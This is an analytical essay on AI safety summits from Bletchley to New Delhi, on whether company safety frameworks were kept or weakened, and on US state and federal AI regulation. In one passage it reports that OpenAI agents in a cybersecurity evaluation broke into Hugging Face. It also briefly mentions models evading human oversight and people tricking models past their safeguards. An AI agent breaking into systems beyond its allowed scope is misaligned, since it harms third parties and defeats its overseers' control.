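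Vance also promised workers that AI would make them more productive without replacing them, and that American workers would have "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions. The unions behind the 2023 letter to Sunak had asked for almost exactly that. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, one of the three organisations that coordinated the letter, told Computer Weekly that Vance was championing competition and a voice for workers, "the very things regulation is needed for", while pushing for deregulation. Brundage, who had helped build a team working on AI and jobs, wrote that there was no plan to make sure AI would assist workers instead of replacing them.

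### Macron's case for investment

Emmanuel Macron also wanted to talk about opportunity, but he did not share Vance's view of rules. He said "We're in the race" and presented Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without smothering it or depending too much on the United States or China. Adamson and Madhani report that he called for global rules and for "fair and open access" to AI for the whole planet.

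The investment pledges and France's nuclear power were central to this case. Without a strong AI industry, Europe would have to rely on systems built elsewhere, whatever its laws required of them. Macron hinted that simpler, more business-friendly rules would help, according to Tasioulas and colleagues. He still wanted Europe to protect intellectual property and children, but CSIS noticed that he named these as the marks of the European model, rather than the fundamental rights and safety that the EU had emphasised since 2020.

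Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke after Vance and also tried to combine the two aims. She said AI "has to be safe" and needs people's confidence, but added that "we have to cut red tape and we will". She announced a plan to bring investment in European AI to €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

Von der Leyen's list of projects also included a European CERN for AI. Marcus had long wanted such a laboratory, partly for safety research, but she presented hers as one of several measures to speed up Europe's use of AI. A publicly funded laboratory could serve both purposes, but only if governments gave it safety work to do.

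### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Vance never mentioned the Paris statement in his speech, and no named American official seems to have explained the refusal to sign it. The closest thing to an official reason came from an anonymous White House official, who objected only to the timing. *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025) quotes the official as calling it "inappropriate" to sign before President Trump's own AI action plan was ready.

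The other American reasons come from second-hand reports. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit*, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. CSIS wrote that Washington "reportedly" disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Both accounts mention objections to the environment and to working through international bodies, but only the first mentions existential risk.

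The newsletter Transformer published the leaked draft in full, which makes these reports easier to judge. Transformer's *Leaked* dates the draft to 30 January. The draft contains nothing about existential risk but a good deal about sustainability and the UN, so if *The Times* was right, the United States got one of its three demands. The French may not have needed persuading to leave out existential risk, since Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final text as identical to the draft, so Marcus's objections to the draft also apply to what governments signed.

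The reported American objections conflict with Marcus's, but Britain gave a reason much closer to his. A government spokesman said the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". But national security covers only some of the risks that Marcus cared about. A text that satisfied Britain could have dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons and still left out discriminatory hiring software. Britain had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which offered little practical clarity.

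Tegmark said that the statement's weakness "led countries not to sign". That fits the British explanation but not the American one. Another spokesperson had said only that Britain would sign what was in its national interests, and several observers doubted the British explanation. Tennison wondered whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues also thought Britain was aligning itself with Washington, and that it already preferred a less precautionary approach than the EU's. None of these observers offered direct evidence of the motive, and Britain's stated explanation could be true even if it also wanted to align with Washington. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes", and that if the United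 States had reason to stay out, Britain should strongly consider doing the same.

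## Where the views part, and what later events show

### Did promises change what companies did?

Marcus had little faith in company promises that nobody could enforce. Martin thought the summits would at least give companies deadlines to meet. Events since 2023 partly support both views.

The first results of Bletchley's plan for testing new models before release were poor. The following spring the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the British institute before releasing them. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules, and others at the laboratories worried about delays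 and leaked trade secrets.

It is less clear that anyone broke a promise. Readers of the newsletter pointed out that nobody had published any agreed terms. One suspected that the only agreement was the vague text on testing from the summit's second day. Another found it odd that, if so, no company had said this when Politico asked. Either way, the plan was too loose for outsiders to tell whether a company was following it.

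The companies had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023, and a year later they were mostly keeping to the letter of them. One promise was to reward outsiders who found faults in their systems. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Google, Microsoft and Meta set up reward schemes but left out important problems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

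Early access later improved. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had voluntary agreements to let an American government centre evaluate their models before release, according to *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, a Fortune essay by Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026).

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline. Ten had not done everything they promised, six of the sixteen got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Some companies published at the last minute. xAI's first draft is dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened.

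By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of them. Ten of those twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The six original signatories that had not published a framework were Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM (which had only summarised its existing practices) and Samsung (which had covered only on-device AI). None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The total was still twelve in September 2026.

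Some of these frameworks did not result from the Seoul summit; Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before Bletchley. But METR had only three to compare in August 2024, and according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve companies announced theirs in 2025. That is decent evidence for Martin's view of deadlines, at least where the task was to produce a document.

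The documents are weaker than the promise. Every signatory had said that in the extreme case it would not develop or deploy a model at all. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as a pause. None scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept.

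Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that these marks are harsh for a young field. The marks also measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best practice among its peers on every point would have scored 54%, so inexperience does not fully explain the low marks.

Companies have also been loosening their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but later dropped the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, but did not list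 every change.

The 75% excludes 173 newly added commitments, which Zhu counted separately. Including them would bring the share down to just under half. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person checked it independently. Still, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute came to a similar view in July 2026. It judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's top grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

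There is less evidence about conduct. The Midas Project, which tracks violations as well as changes, wrote in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seemed to set commitments aside when they got in the way of a release. One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project thought that, under OpenAI's own framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and listed the case under "Evading the rules". This is a watchdog's reading of a company document, and no regulator or court has endorsed it.

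Just after Seoul, the Center for AI Safety warned that companies could break such commitments "without serious repercussions" (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*). A reader with experience of other industries disagreed, arguing that a company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy and may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders. Voluntary rules are also often a first step towards law.

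That last part has come true. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to have one. But a Californian developer writes its own framework and may revise it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Across all the revisions, Zhu found that 72% of changes to existing commitments weakened them after the Californian law took effect, compared with 78% before.

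The Seoul summit probably led several companies to publish rules they would not have published otherwise, and gave legislators something to build on. It did not stop the companies from relaxing those rules, which was Marcus's main worry about promises.

### Was a weak agreement better than none?

Marcus feared governments would sign an empty text and then feel free to do nothing. If he was right, signatories should have done less afterwards. Martin thought Bletchley had done no harm and that something useful might come of it.

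The institutes and the scientific report that came out of Bletchley did last, but both changed. When the British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the evaluations described in the Fortune essay. Concern about cyberattacks and weapons survived the change in political mood better than concern about the everyday harms that worried the unions and campaigners whose letter Marcus signed.

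The British institute, however, studies how people might lose control of advanced AI systems, as well as the threats from criminals and hostile states. Governments need such research, and companies have less reason to publish it. But the institute is not a regulator and cannot block a model's release.

Bengio's group has continued the scientific report, publishing updates between editions and a second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. The group now also tracks the Seoul commitments, comparing which dangers each company tests for and what it plans to do if a model crosses a threshold. In the November 2025 update, the group wrote that many of these measures were still voluntary and that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

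It is hard to say how much of this depended on the Bletchley Declaration. The British institute grew out of an existing government taskforce, and Sunak might have launched it and the scientific report without 28 countries agreeing on a text, though the summit gave him an occasion and an audience. The Paris signatories set up no body to work on severe risks, so their statement could not lead to anything similar. In that respect, later events favour Martin's view of Bletchley but do not contradict Marcus's view of Paris.

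Britain offers the best evidence for Marcus's fear. In 2024 its government said it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI. Two years later, in the Fortune essay, Sonnenfeld and colleagues still grouped Britain with Singapore as countries that relied on voluntary frameworks and industry partnerships. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others agreed to another set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles, after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

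One would expect this if promises were replacing law, but it could have other causes. Britain changed government in 2024, and several observers thought the new one wanted to stay close to Washington. Nobody has shown that a minister dropped a bill because Bletchley had already dealt with the problem. Voluntary commitments also did not prevent legislation in California, where lawmakers based a law on company frameworks.

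### Was there too much regulation or almost none?

When Vance complained of excessive regulation in February 2025, Marcus replied that the United States had almost none. He was broadly right. Colorado and Utah had passed general AI laws in 2024, but with delayed start dates and expiry clauses, and no state or federal law dealt specifically with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

That changed quickly in the states. Their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*. Many of the new laws concern narrower matters such as deepfakes. By October 2026 three states had laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and other states had taken different approaches:

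- California's law, known as SB 53, covers the largest developers and gives them 15 days to report a serious incident.
- New York allows 72 hours for such reports and is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.
- Illinois also has a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.
- Texas bans certain intentional misuses of AI and lets companies try out systems under supervision for 36 months.
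- Connecticut's legislature dropped a plan for compulsory audits of developers and settled for more transparency to consumers.

The federal government mostly went the other way. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a moratorium on them. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September 2026 the only AI measure Congress seemed able to pass before the midterm elections was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs. Days later six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House, again voluntary, that included outside audits and oversight by their boards, the Korean journalist 유 (2026) reported in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*.

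Marcus had already called this approach insufficient in a PBS News television interview, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later he argued on Fox Business that the White House's safety frameworks were insufficient too, and warned that AI would cost lives (Moriarty (2026), *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

In the Fortune essay, Marcus and his co-authors, two writers on business and policy, complained that the United States had produced many bills without a way of telling good ones from bad. (In a note to his newsletter readers, *US AI policy is a clumsy mess*, Marcus called the 1,200 bills "state and federal", but they were state bills.) They proposed three questions for any bill. Would existing law already cover the harm if the bill said "software" instead of "AI"? Do the benefits outweigh the costs, including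 the cost to smaller competitors? Does the rule apply to somebody who can prevent the harm, and can the responsible agency enforce it?

By this test, they rejected compulsory approval of frontier models "as currently floated". They argued that most harm arises when people use a model, that open models would escape the rule, that no federal agency could do the evaluations, and that approval would protect the four or five companies able to afford it. Yet Marcus had asked the Senate for an approval process in 2023, as the essay mentions. They did not rule out a better version limited to weapons and cyberattacks, though it would still be much narrower than the process he had proposed to the Senate.

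The essay is also a little inconsistent about hiring software. The authors list discriminatory automated hiring among harms that existing law does not address, but elsewhere they write that state bills on it often duplicate federal civil rights law.

This is closer to Vance's position than anything Marcus wrote about Paris, particularly on compliance costs and on rules that favour incumbents. But Marcus had two co-authors, and all three opposed a broad federal ban on state laws. Their evidence that regulation drives companies away is also thin. They cite Elon Musk moving SpaceX and X to Texas, but he was protesting against a Californian law on schools and pupils' gender identity. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (September 2026), Marcus opposed a permanent ban on the most advanced AI, but wrote that "we certainly need an AI agency" and that a temporary pause,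 perhaps of several years, might be necessary.

"Almost none" was a fair description of American law in early 2025, but it is now out of date for several states. "Excessive" is harder to defend, because the new frontier laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report accidents, and their effects are only starting to show. California is still working out how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

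Security incidents in 2026 made the argument more urgent. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, yet these did not prevent the attack. But the court has not ruled, and nobody can know whether a stronger summit text would have made OpenAI more careful. The incident also slightly weakens Marcus's complaint that Bletchley dwelt on distant dangers, because the Seoul ministers had named systems that evade human oversight as a risk, and that risk was current two years later.

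### Was Paris an exception?

The summit after Paris did not go back to the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. This is evidence against blaming the Paris result on its hosts or on an American administration then three weeks into office.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was much larger than the Bletchley summit, which had 150 participants, and its exhibition drew enormous crowds. Investment was again a large part of the news. Two Indian conglomerates made pledges over several years, about $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the total for infrastructure at more than $250 billion, compared with the €109 billion Macron had announced a year earlier.

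More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. It was non-binding, like the others, and dealt mainly with access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". His government still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that doing so committed it to very little.

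New Delhi therefore looks like a continuation of Paris with a better diplomatic result. More signatories did not mean a stronger agreement, which fits Marcus's reasons for opposing the Paris draft. The New Delhi outcome also makes it harder to blame France alone for the weakness of the Paris statement.

Marcus may not have written anything about the New Delhi summit. In the Fortune essay three months later, he and his co-authors compared the approaches of the EU, China, Singapore and Britain but did not mention the summits.
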